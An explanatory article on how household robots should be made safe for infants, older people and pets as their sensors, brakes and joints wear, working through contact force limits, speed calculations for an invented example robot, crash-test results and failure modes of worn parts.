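# How household robots should act around infants, older people and pets as their hardware wears out

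## Household robots, wear and the bystanders at risk

A household robot is a machine that moves around a home and does physical work without a person steering each movement. Most of those in use clean floors or cut grass. Newer ones have arms, and a few have legs. They share rooms with people and animals who had no say in buying them. A vulnerable bystander is any person or animal near the robot who is easily hurt or cannot reliably notice, understand or avoid it, such as a baby crawling across the kitchen, a 90-year-old woman with a walking frame or a dog asleep in the hall.

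The robot also gets old. Its camera lenses haze over, its gears loosen, its brakes grip less well and its battery holds less charge. Makers mostly test safety on new robots, but a family may keep one for five years or longer. Keeping it safe for that long means working out how it should behave once its parts have worn and when it should stop working altogether.

### The robots in homes now

Manufacturers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, 37% more than the year before, according to an International Federation of Robotics press release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). The total does not separate vacuum cleaners, which weigh a few kilograms and mostly bump into things, from lawn mowers, which have spinning blades. It also covers only a sample of suppliers and is not scaled up to the whole industry, so true sales are presumably higher.

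Humanoids, robots with roughly the shape of a person, are rare by comparison. The federation counted their sales for the first time in the latest edition of its yearbook, according to idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026). It recorded about 7,000 full-size machines (taller than 140 cm) in 2025, roughly one for every 4,900 consumer robots, and their makers intended them for commercial and professional work. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives about 2,500 humanoid shipments for 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. The three numbers may not be comparable, because the federation leaves out shorter humanoids and those for research or entertainment.

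Wheeled robots with arms fall between the robot vacuum cleaner and the humanoid. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026) describes two of them spreading a quilt from opposite sides of a bed at a trade fair in Wuzhen, China, with one pausing whenever the other lost its grip. Their maker is placing them in hotels, laundries and care facilities before it tries private homes. The industry expects the first of these more capable robots to reach ordinary households in three to five years, for jobs such as fetching things, simple tidying, patrolling the house and giving older people non-medical help.

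The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and plans its first US deliveries for 2026, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder chores. Remote supervision is no substitute for protection on the robot itself, because the robot has to stop without help if the home's internet connection drops while its arm is moving.

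The most detailed recent test of how reliably household robots finish a job comes from Figure, a Californian humanoid maker. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced on 17 September 2026 that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots do three chores there without any new training. The robots had learned the chores elsewhere, and the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them. 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copied the counts from Figure's charts. The counts compare robots whose software first trained on Index, a large dataset of human behaviour, with robots that skipped this step.

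| Chore | What counted as done | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both quilt corners in place, quilt flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

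Figure gave no partial credit, so its scoring is harsher than it looks. If the attempts were independent, a robot that handled each of 14 toys correctly 94% of the time would clear the whole room only about 40% of the time. Rachman and colleagues similarly note that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements.

A robot's success at chores does not show whether it moves safely, because it can make a bed perfectly while backing into a toddler, and some failures, such as dropping a towel, hurt nobody. Figure's testers stopped an attempt and scored it as a failure whenever a person had to step in for safety. The success counts do not show how many of the 183 failures were of this kind, which would be more useful for a parent to know.

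Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of care robots. The review reported benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety. The studies covered several types of robot, and they do not establish that the humanoids now on sale can safely give personal care.

### From sensing to motion

A household robot runs the same loop many times a second. Cameras and rangefinders measure the room, encoders measure the angles of the joints and wheels, and a bumper or force sensor may register touch. Software combines these readings into an estimate of where the robot is, how its arm is positioned and what is nearby. A planner picks the next goal and a path towards it. A controller turns that path into commands for the actuators, the parts that produce motion, such as a motor with its gears and brake. The sensors measure the result on the next pass through the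 loop.

The stages run at different speeds. In Figure's *Helix*, an earlier version of the software in the 30-home trial, a slow system handles the overall goal and a fast one issues actions 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a layer later added beneath these two, a small neural network that takes in the state of every joint and the motion of the body and sends each joint a command 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this network entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, and randomly varied the simulated conditions so that the result would carry over to real robots. Those conditions may or may not have covered an elbow whose gears have loosened over five years of use.

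An error early in the loop affects every later step. If a camera with a hazy lens places a crawling baby 15 cm further away than she is, the planner will correctly compute a path based on that wrong position, and the motors will follow it accurately.

For this reason, designers add safety functions rather than relying on the planner for protection. These are parts of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. One stops the robot when a person is too close. Others cap its speed, cut power to the wheels when the bumper touches something, or apply a brake to keep the arm from dropping when the power goes off. A safety function runs beside the main loop, ideally with its own sensor and simple logic, and its stop command overrides anything the planner has requested. Engineers can check a function this small far more thoroughly than a large neural network.

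A household robot's planner is rarely fully separate from its safety functions. It may have its own computer, but it usually shares the wheels, brakes and battery with them. Even a stop command that arrives on time depends on the brake pads, so as they wear, ordinary control and emergency protection both get worse.

### Degradation, faults and failures

Degradation, or wear, is the gradual loss of performance in a sensor, actuator, battery or structure through use and age. For instance, as the rubber on a robot's wheels wears smooth, the robot needs slightly more distance to stop on a kitchen floor.

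A fault is an abnormal condition in a part, whether or not it affects the robot's behavior yet. For example, a chipped tooth in the elbow gear is a fault even if the arm only clicks and keeps carrying cups to the table for weeks.

A failure is the loss of a function that the robot should perform. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner has a downward-facing sensor that should stop it at the top of the stairs. If the sensor no longer detects the edge and the robot drives over it, that is a failure, even if the brushes still work. Wear can cause a fault, and a fault can lead to a failure, but neither step is certain. Many failures have nothing to do with age, such as those caused by someone dropping the robot or by a bug in an update.

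A silent fault is one that the robot's own checks do not reveal. Suppose dust and pet hair jam a bumper switch in the open position. The switch now gives the same signal as a working bumper that is touching nothing, so the robot reports no problem and carries on cleaning. The first sign of the fault may be a cat pinned against the skirting board. The same fault often does less harm around healthy adults, because they step aside, notice that the robot kept pushing, and switch it off. An infant cannot do that, and a frail person may not be quick enough.

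A robot in perfect working order can hurt someone too, and it may be impossible to tell from the outside whether wear was the cause. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 5 June 2026) describes a video in which a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, accidentally kicked a child in the chest. Nothing found so far attributes the kick to wear, and the video alone could hardly settle the matter. A leg that swings exactly as commanded into a child the robot's cameras missed looks much the same as a leg that swings too far because its joint sensor has slipped. Telling them apart would require the robot's record of commands and joint angles, and probably an inspection of the leg. The video is therefore evidence that robots do hit children, but not of how often wear is to blame.

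### The example robot

Figures for how a particular household robot ages are hard to find, so the calculations from here on use one invented robot with wheels and a single arm. Every number in its specification is made up.

| Property | New | Worn |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 40 kg | 40 kg |
| Cruising speed | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Braking (loss of speed per second) | 1.0 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
| Reaction time | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
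| Position error | 5 cm | 15 cm |

Reaction time is the time between something coming into the sensors' view and the brakes starting to slow the robot. It can increase with age because a noisier sensor needs more readings to confirm that a person is there, and a loose brake takes longer to grip. Position error is how far off the robot's estimate of its position relative to a person or object can be.

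Suppose the new and worn robots are both travelling at cruising speed when they detect an obstacle at the same point on the floor. The new robot rolls 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 m before it starts to brake and another 0.5² ÷ (2 × 1.0) = 0.125 m while braking, so it stops after 0.225 m. The worn robot rolls 0.15 m before braking and about 0.21 m while braking, so it stops after about 0.36 m.

The worn robot needs about 13 cm more to stop, and it is still moving at four-fifths of cruising speed at the 22.5 cm point, where the new robot would have stopped in a test. It travels 15 cm before it starts braking, which leaves 7.5 cm to slow down. Its speed at that point is therefore the square root of 0.5² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.075, or 0.4 m/s. The position error adds to the extra stopping distance. No part has failed, but the sensor detects the obstacle later and the brake is weaker than before.

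### Why approval of a new robot does not settle year five

A stopping test measures how well a robot stops with the brakes, sensors and floor used. Approval under safety standards can require more, and a careful maker adds a safety margin, tests parts until they fail and prescribes regular servicing. But the margin depends on a prediction about wear, and two robots of the same model can wear very differently. A robot used on clean parquet in a small flat may wear much less than one that climbs over door thresholds in a house with two long-haired dogs and an owner who has never read the maintenance instructions.

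Long records of use near people are scarce, at least for the newer machines. In one of the better-documented humanoid deployments, Figure's previous robot positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, over about 1,250 operating hours in ten months, according to BMW's account in Salvador. A household robot that works two hours a day would pass 1,250 hours before the end of its second year and reach 3,650 hours in five years. BMW added safety barriers and partitions for the pilot, which a family could not easily do in a kitchen. The factory hours are therefore some evidence of how long such a robot can keep working, but little evidence of how it behaves near a child as its hardware ages.

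In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety. Recent trends included methods for coping with hardware failures and falls. Sárosi also found that key safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology was advancing.

Older people, children and pets may enter a home robot's working area at any moment, as 苏 points out, and which of them live in the home can also change after the robot is bought. A couple may have children, or a grandfather may move in after a hip operation. A safety assessment that assumed two alert adults, and set injury limits to match, would then no longer describe the home. Software updates can also make the assessment out of date. If an update lets a four-year-old robot lift heavier pans, its aging elbow joint has to carry a load that the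 original tests may never have included.

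## Setting contact limits for infants, older people and pets

A household robot will eventually touch someone, so its designer has to decide how hard a contact is acceptable. Usually, researchers measure how much force a body part, such as a shin or a hand, can take before it hurts, and engineers use that to calculate the fastest speed at which the robot may hit it. The best-known limits come from tests on healthy adults and apply to factory robots. They are a reasonable starting point for healthy adults at home, but a poor one for infants, frail older people and pets.

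### Impact and clamping

In an impact, the robot hits a body part that is free to move away, as when its base bumps a man's shin in an open hallway. The force lasts a fraction of a second. In clamping, the robot traps a body part against something, as when its arm pins a hand against a cupboard door, and the force can last as long as the robot keeps pushing.

Driving slowly reduces the force of an impact but does not limit the force of clamping. If the 40 kg example robot drives all four of its wheels and they grip the floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, it can push with 0.5 × 40 × 9.8 = 196 newtons (N), about the weight of a 20 kg suitcase. It could pin someone to a wall with that force even when moving slowly, so its motors need a force limit as well as a speed limit.

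Some contacts are hard to classify because ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, defines clamping in conflicting ways, as Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues showed in *ISO/TS 15066* (2022). One definition depends only on whether the body part can recoil, and a later one adds that the force must last. Many factory robots back away as soon as they sense a collision, so the force on a trapped hand may last only a fifth of a second. That contact is clamping under the first definition but too short to count under the second. Kirschner and colleagues set out five ways an assessor could treat it, with different force limits and assumptions about the mass of the hand.

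### Where the adult limits come from

ISO/TS 15066 sets contact limits for 29 points across 12 regions of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated this specification, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The limits went into Annex M of Part 2 unchanged, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli note in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026).

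The force limits in the table below come from *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) is the source for the other two columns. Effective mass is the share of the body's mass that takes part in the collision. It is 0.6 kg for a free hand and the mass of the whole body for a standing adult's shin, because the leg cannot recoil.

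| Body region | Clamping limit | Impact limit | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | None set | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Face | 65 N | None set | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg |

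The specification also limits pressure, because a sharp corner hurts more than a flat panel at the same force. Those limits come from a University of Mainz study in which a device pressed slowly on each of the 29 points in 100 healthy adults. The volunteers pushed a button when they reached their pain threshold, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). Each limit is the third quartile of the results, which means about three-quarters of the thresholds were at or below it, so most of the volunteers would have felt some pain at the limit.

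The force limits have weaker support. A German research institute based them on about 180 published sources and aimed to keep them below the mildest grade of injury on the scale used in accident medicine. The doubling of these limits for impacts comes from two earlier papers. DGUV considered both choices cautious enough but noted that further research was under way.

Newer experiments have not filled the gap in data for infants and older people. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, for example, covers impacts at two places on the bodies of 37 adults aged 19 to 32. Nobody appears to have published comparable pain thresholds for infants, who could not press the button used to report pain.

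The head has no impact allowance. DGUV tells designers to arrange the workplace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head, even when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Designers must minimize any remaining risk and measure the contact, and the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, also listed head and neck impacts as not allowed. A factory engineer can meet this rule by keeping the arm below neck height, but no working height is safe for everyone's head in a home, where a crawling baby's head is level with the robot's bumper.

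### From a force limit to a speed limit

To convert a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue, and its stiffness k is the force needed per unit of distance the tissue is squeezed. Zanella and colleagues give the full derivation.

Suppose the robot hits a motionless person at speed v. At the moment of greatest squeeze, the robot and the body part are moving together. Momentum has not changed, so their shared speed is v × m_robot ÷ (m_robot + m_human). The pair has less kinetic energy than the robot had on its own, and the difference is ½μv², where

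μ = 1 ÷ (1/m_human + 1/m_robot).

The model assumes that all this energy goes into squeezing the tissue. A spring pushing back with force F stores F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed at which the force just reaches its limit:

v = F ÷ √(μk).

The peak force is the same whether or not the two then bounce apart, because it occurs before they separate. If the person is moving too, v is the speed at which the two approach each other.

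For the example robot and an adult's chest, both masses are 40 kg, so μ is 20 kg. The stiffness of 25 N/mm is 25,000 N/m, and √(20 × 25,000) is 707. The speed limit is therefore 280 ÷ 707, or 0.40 m/s.

The human figures match the published table, but the robot's mass needs more thought. When the example robot drives into someone, all 40 kg of it are moving, plus anything in its gripper, such as a full saucepan. The simplified formula for robot arms in ISO/TS 15066 counts the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, which suits an arm bolted to a bench because the parts near the base hardly move. Applied to the example robot, it would give only 20 kg and a speed limit of 0.48 m/s.

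| Contact between the example robot and an adult | Force limit | Effective mass of body part | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 40 kg | 0.40 m/s |
| Chest against a wall, brief | 280 N | Immovable | 0.28 m/s |
| Chest against a wall, lasting | 140 N | Immovable | 0.14 m/s |
| Shin, standing in the open | 260 N | 75 kg | 0.21 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 1.33 m/s |
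| Hand against a cupboard, brief | 280 N | Immovable | 0.16 m/s |
| Hand against a cupboard, lasting | 140 N | Immovable | 0.08 m/s |

The rows marked "immovable" follow Zanella and colleagues, who point out that ISO/TS 15066 does not adjust the masses for a trapped person and recommend treating the trapped part as infinitely heavy. This makes μ equal to the robot's own mass. For a hand, the highest permitted speed in the table is 16 times the lowest. Most of that difference comes from whether the hand can move, which the robot may not detect.

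The example robot cruises at 0.5 m/s, which is too fast for every contact in the table except a free hand. A low wheeled base will usually hit an adult's shin, where the limit is 0.21 m/s. A worn robot is still moving at 0.4 m/s where a new one would have stopped, which is barely within the limit for a chest and nearly twice the limit for a shin. DGUV lists worn joints and brakes among the reasons contact forces change over time, and recommends yearly inspections for factory robots.

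Future limits may be lower. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on contact with moving machine parts, allows 120 N for an impact that the same person suffers at most once a day and 44 N for more frequent ones. Applying those forces to the adult chest would cut the speed limit to 0.17 and 0.06 m/s, respectively. The force limits equal the draft's pressure limits multiplied by its minimum contact area of 0.8 cm², so they may suit a small hard knob better than a broad bumper. The draft covers only adults and contacts up to the shoulders, and it leaves out injuries from a fall after the contact. It went back to its committee instead of being published.

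### The same calculation for a 10 kg child

A one-year-old usually weighs about 10 kg. If the example robot hits a standing one-year-old in the chest and the child's whole body takes part in the collision, μ is 8 kg. With the adult force limit and stiffness, the speed limit is 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000), or 0.63 m/s.

The formula allows the robot to move at 0.63 m/s near a one-year-old, compared with 0.40 m/s near an adult. A lighter body is pushed away more easily, so an impact at the same speed compresses the chest less. But an impact at 0.63 m/s would accelerate the child to 0.50 m/s in about 0.03 seconds, and a one-year-old who has just learned to stand would almost certainly fall. The formula doesn't account for the fall, and it uses an adult force limit, though a small chest may tolerate less force.

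There are no agreed values for a child's force limit or chest stiffness. The table uses trial values of half and a quarter of the adult force limit, and half and double the adult stiffness, only to show how much the result changes.

| Force limit | 12.5 N/mm | 25 N/mm | 50 N/mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 N (adult) | 0.89 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| 140 N | 0.44 m/s | 0.31 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 70 N | 0.22 m/s | 0.16 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

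The calculated speeds differ by a factor of eight. If the child has a sofa behind her, the middle stiffness and the lowest force give 0.07 m/s. If the robot hits her head, the formula can't give a speed because there is no impact limit to put into it.

A cautious designer would use the lowest values in the table and limit the robot to about 0.1 m/s within reach of a small child. At that speed, the robot would take 50 seconds to cross a five-metre living room. This limit is a judgment made without the right data, and better measurements might show that it is needlessly slow or still too fast.

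### Crash tests with a child dummy

The best direct evidence on children comes from a Swiss car-crash laboratory. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility robot into a 15 kg dummy about a metre tall, representing a child aged three to five. The robot weighed 60 kg on its own and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. Its flat nylon front hit the child dummy 14 times, at speeds from 1.0 to 3.2 m/s.

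At 3.1 m/s, the heavier robot squeezed the dummy's chest by 27.6 mm, from which the researchers estimated a 51% chance of serious injury. The lighter one squeezed it by 23.4 mm, for a 32% chance. A blow to the head at the same speed carried a 14% chance of serious injury. The researchers found no significant risk of serious injury to the head or chest at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s.

These results are limited evidence that a robot travelling at 0.5 m/s is safe. In crash testing, a serious injury means something like several broken ribs, and a much milder contact can be painful or frightening. The probabilities are also scaled down from adult figures, because researchers have little injury data on real children. A standing dummy the size of a preschooler cannot represent a crawling baby.

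The chest tests allow a rough check of the speed formula. The 60 kg robot produced a peak force of 1,260 N at 3.1 m/s, or about 406 N for each metre per second. With adult stiffness and the dummy's full 15 kg, the formula predicts 548 N for each metre per second. Either the chest is softer than an adult's, at about 14 N/mm, or it is stiffer and only about 3 kg of the child's mass takes part in the impact. Under either explanation, the example robot would hit this child's chest with roughly 200 N at cruising speed.

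A crash test can therefore measure the combined effect of mass and stiffness without separating them, but it can't determine how much force is acceptable for a child. At cruising speed, the example robot passes if the child's limit is the same as the adult's, 280 N, but fails if it is half that.

Paez-Granados and Billard simulated head impacts at speeds below those they had tested. The simulation predicted concussion in children under 18 kg with the robot moving at 0.15 m/s. They had fitted the model to three head impacts, the slowest at 1.0 m/s, so the 0.15 m/s figure is better treated as a warning than as a measurement. The simulation also suggested that reducing a robot's mass helps little until it is below about 20 kg. Rubber covering helped much more, cutting peak head acceleration by up to 82%.

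Padding matters because a robot cannot control how fast a child moves towards it. A baby may crawl head first towards a robot because the robot is moving. A toddler can change direction in one step and does not know how long a robot takes to stop. Paez-Granados and Billard give 1.1 m/s as an ordinary walking pace for a child, so a child who walks into a parked robot hits it at more than twice the example robot's cruising speed.

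### Older people: brittle bones, thin skin and falls

The same laboratory drove the 133 kg robot into the lower legs of a dummy representing an average-sized man of 81.5 kg. The estimated chance of a broken shinbone was 7.7% at 1.0 m/s, 14.9% at 1.5 m/s and 33.2% at 3.1 m/s. For people over 70, Paez-Granados and Billard cite a fracture risk 1.68 times as high in men and 1.89 times as high in women. Multiplying the 1.0 m/s estimate by 1.89 gives about 15% for an older woman. The robot in that test was over three times as heavy as the example robot and moving twice as fast, so her risk from the example robot should be lower, but nobody has measured it.

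Skin also becomes thinner and less elastic with age. A gripper edge sliding along an older person's forearm can tear the skin at a force that would leave a younger arm unmarked. The Mainz device pressed into the skin without dragging across it, so its results do not cover this kind of injury.

Falls are probably the greater danger at household speeds. In the crash tests, the child dummy hit concrete hard enough to cause a serious head injury in 7 of 14 trials, and the adult dummy did so in 1 of the 3 trials in which it fell. The robot's speed made little difference, because most of the energy in a fall comes from the person's height and weight. A dummy cannot step or put out a hand to catch itself, so these tests show how severe a fall can be but not how often a nudge causes one.

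A healthy adult usually recovers from a nudge by stepping back. A 90-year-old with a walking frame may need several seconds to turn around, and her frame may block the only way out. DGUV requires that a factory robot not knock its operator over, but its force limits include no separate figure for balance. At the adult chest limit of 0.40 m/s, the example robot would accelerate an effective mass of 40 kg to 0.20 m/s, which might topple some people and leave others unharmed.

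A robot may cause a fall without touching the person first. If it rolls up silently behind a woman at the sink and stops 30 cm away, it passes every contact test, but she may still turn, take fright and fall over it. There seem to be no reliable figures on how often this happens, partly because an accident report would probably record it as an ordinary fall.

### Pets and hedgehogs

No table of force limits exists for a cat's ribs or a dog's tail. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the safety standard for personal care robots known as ISO 13482, covers domestic animals where appropriate. It acknowledges that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on impacts existed at the time. It expresses hope for fuller figures in later editions for groups such as children, older people and pregnant women, but does not list animals among them.

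The most relevant experiments on animals tested garden robots. Rasmussen and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, ran 18 robot lawn mowers into dead hedgehogs. Some models caused severe damage and others consistently caused none. None detected a carcass without touching it, and none detected the smallest, which were juveniles still dependent on their mothers.

*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2024) tested 19 models of mower. All but one again had to touch a hedgehog carcass to detect it. Larger hedgehogs were less likely to be damaged, and height mattered more than any other measure of size. Whether the carcass was frozen or thawed made no difference. The researchers used the results to design a standard safety test, intended to replace carcasses with dummies.

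These mowers have blades, so the injuries are weak evidence of the harm a blunt indoor robot could do. The effect of height is more relevant to indoor robots. A bumper set to catch a chair leg or an adult's ankle may pass over a low body without detecting it, and this could happen with a kitten or a baby's outstretched hand as well as a hedgehog.

Animals also differ in how they respond to an approaching machine. *Facing Danger* (Rasmussen et al., 2024) tested how 50 live hedgehogs reacted to a mower with its blades disabled. The hedgehogs took up seven different positions, and whether an individual was generally shy or bold did not predict its reaction. Pets' reactions are at least as varied. A cat may bolt, a terrier may attack the wheels, and an old deaf dog may sleep until the robot reaches it. Designers therefore cannot assume that an animal will move when the robot beeps.

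### Harm without a collision

A speed limit does little to protect a finger or a paw under a wheel. If the example robot's weight rests evenly on four wheels, each wheel presses down with 98 N even when the robot is parked, which is below the adult clamping limit of 140 N for a hand. Spread over 0.5 cm² of fingertip, that force produces a pressure of 196 N/cm², which is also below the adult limits for a forefinger. The robot could therefore meet every published limit with a wheel resting on a baby's finger. Covers that reach almost to the floor would prevent this better than any limit on force.

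Hair poses a different problem because it can wind around moving parts. A child lying on the carpet may get her hair caught in a brush or around an axle, and the motor then reels it in. A wheel that pushes with 49 N at its rim can pull with 490 N on hair wrapped around an axle one-tenth of the wheel's radius. The robot's arm can also pinch where two links fold together like scissors. Designers can close these gaps or make them too wide to pinch, but a cracked cover may reopen a closed gap.

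An otherwise harmless stop can be dangerous when the robot is carrying hot liquid. When the example robot brakes at 1.0 m/s², the surface of the tea it is carrying tilts by about 6 degrees. In a cup 8 cm across, the tea rises 4 mm at the rim, and perhaps twice that as it sloshes. Braking harder would stop the robot sooner but spill more tea. Fresh tea can scald almost at once, and a baby on the floor has thin skin and can't move away. A sealed lid would remove most of the risk, as would a rule against carrying hot drinks in a room with a child.

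The most energetic accident may be a stationary robot tipping over. The example robot has 5 joules of kinetic energy at cruising speed, but if it tips over and its centre of mass drops by 0.4 m, it releases about 157 joules, some 30 times as much. A child beneath it cannot recoil because she is on the floor.

A household robot may tip over easily. If its centre of mass is 0.2 m behind the front wheels and the gripper reaches 0.6 m in front of them, about 13 kg hanging from the gripper is enough. A three-year-old swinging on the arm would tip it. ISO's *Robotics*, the draft revision of ISO 13482, has separate clauses on instability during travel, while carrying loads and in a collision.

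ISO's *Robotics* (2020), a technical report that accompanies ISO 13482, describes test methods for some of these hazards, covering collision injuries, contact force, hot surfaces and stability on slopes and steps. The report warned that laboratories had not yet tried the methods widely and advised users to apply them with care.

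## Finding which worn parts endanger bystanders

A household robot has hundreds of parts, and most of them can wear out without hurting anyone. Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find the ones that could cause harm. They list each part, the ways it can fail, what the robot would then do, and whether anyone would notice. In a home with vulnerable bystanders, they need to trace each failure through to any injury it could cause.

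Dust on the example robot's camera, for instance, reduces the image's contrast, so the software fails to detect a baby on a rug of a similar colour. The robot does not slow down, and its base hits the baby's head. Nobody notices the fault beforehand, because the robot still finds its way around and tidies the toys. An entry that listed only "poorer image" as the effect would be correct, but it would not tell the baby's parents about the danger.

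Published risk lists do not always include harm to people. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) includes a risk table for a mobile robot on a work site. The table lists robot failure as the consequence of excess dust, and it lists damage to the robot even where the danger is contact with a worker.

Many parts need more than one entry because they can fail in opposite ways. A bumper switch that is stuck pressed constantly signals a collision, so the robot won't move and the owner calls for a repair. If the switch is stuck released, the robot keeps pushing against whoever or whatever it has hit.

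### Cameras, depth sensors and cliff sensors

Lenses collect dust, grease and scratches. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) tested pedestrian detectors on road images. As image quality fell, the detectors found a smaller share of the people present (recall), but the share of their detections that were correct (precision) stayed high. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found a similar pattern in drone detection, with recall dropping much more sharply than precision. Neither study tested detecting babies indoors, but the pattern explains why a dirty camera tends to go unnoticed. The detections the robot still makes look right, and nothing in them shows that it missed a baby.

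A depth camera with two lenses computes distance from the small difference between their images, so it miscalculates distance if one lens turns relative to the other. *RoboCap* (Ali, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift in camera-equipped hats that people wore outside the laboratory, and plotted it for 150 hats. Heat and mechanical stress had typically turned the lenses by 0.5 degrees since they left the factory, which produced an error of 1 to 2 cm at arm's length (about 0.65 m).

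This kind of error grows with the square of distance, so the same fault would cause an error of roughly 9 to 19 cm at 2 m. The worn example robot's position error of 15 cm falls within that range. A robot's camera mount may be stiffer than a hat, but it also gets knocked against table legs. Ali and colleagues removed most of the drift by recalibrating the cameras in software once per recording session.

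A cliff sensor shines infrared light at the floor and measures how much comes back. In *CREATE* (2018), a dataset recorded with a small wheeled robot, the reading dropped to zero when someone lifted the robot off the ground. Dust that blocks the light therefore has the same effect as a staircase, and the robot stops needlessly, which is annoying but safe. Dirt that reflects the beam back into the sensor is dangerous, because the robot detects a floor where there is none.

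Tapo, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, tells owners whose machine has fallen downstairs to wipe the cliff sensor with a damp cloth. So for some owners, the fall is the first sign that something is wrong with the sensor. If the 40 kg example robot fell down a staircase 2.6 m high, it would release about 1,000 joules, about 200 times its kinetic energy at cruising speed.

### Bumpers and force sensors

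Bumpers can fail because a switch jams, the foam hardens, or a wire breaks where it flexes. If engineers wire the switch so that a press opens the circuit, a broken wire gives the same signal as a collision, and the robot stops. This does not help with a jammed bumper, because the switch never moves. Touch-sensitive covers have a similar weakness, since a dead patch can give the same reading as a patch nobody is touching.

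Many force sensors measure how far a small metal part bends. Heat and overloads can change their readings by a fixed percentage, by a fixed amount, or both. Suppose the sensor in the example robot's wrist reads 20% low, and the robot stops pushing when the reading reaches 100 N. The true force is then 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125 N. The designer may have chosen 100 N to stay below the adult clamping limit of 110 N for the abdomen, but the robot now exceeds that limit without warning. Lowering the threshold to 80 N would make the robot stop at 100 N of true force again, as long as the error never grows beyond 20%.

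If a robot is set to stop pushing at 100 N, a force sensor that reads 20% too low would let it push with 125 N, and one that always reads 20 N too low would let it push with 120 N. But near a baby, a designer might want the arm to stop at 15 N. The 20% error would raise that to 19 N, while the fixed error would raise it to 35 N. Fixed errors therefore matter most when the force limit is low.

Temperature alone can cause a fixed error this large. *Air-Chamber Based Soft Six-Axis Force/Torque Sensor for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) gives a drift of up to 0.2% of full range per degree Celsius for a commercial sensor. At that rate, the reading from a sensor with a 500 N range could shift by 20 N as the sensor warmed by 20 degrees. Drift can be much smaller when the temperature is steadier. *Compact Optical Single-axis Joint Torque Sensor Using Redundant Photo-Reflectors and Quadratic-Programming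 Calibration* (2026) tested three sensors for an hour under a 10 N·m load and found a typical error of at most about 0.3%.

*Real-Time Non-Contact Force Compensation for Wrist-Mounted Force/Torque Sensors* (2026), a paper on surgical training robots, reports that the sensor's zero point drifted enough to need frequent recalibration, sometimes before each run. A household robot could remove much of this error by resetting its zero every morning. The reset would not reveal a sensor that reads forces 20% too low, because that sensor still reads zero when nothing is touching it.

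### Joints and hands

A joint's encoder often reads a marked disc or a magnet on the shaft. Dirt can corrupt the reading, and the disc or magnet can slip. A slip of one degree at the shoulder puts the end of a 0.7 m arm about 12 mm from where the software calculates it to be. An encoder on the motor side of the gears also can't detect looseness between the motor and the arm.

Backlash, the free play between gear teeth, grows as the teeth wear. *X2-N* (2026) describes a 31 kg humanoid with wheels built into its legs. Backlash in one ankle joint rose from about 5 to 50 arcminutes after "extended usage", which the paper does not give in hours. At the end of a 0.7 m arm, the same change would increase free play from 1 mm to 10 mm. Screws also came loose, and an aluminium locking part wore by up to 0.5 mm over more than 80 loaded cycles.

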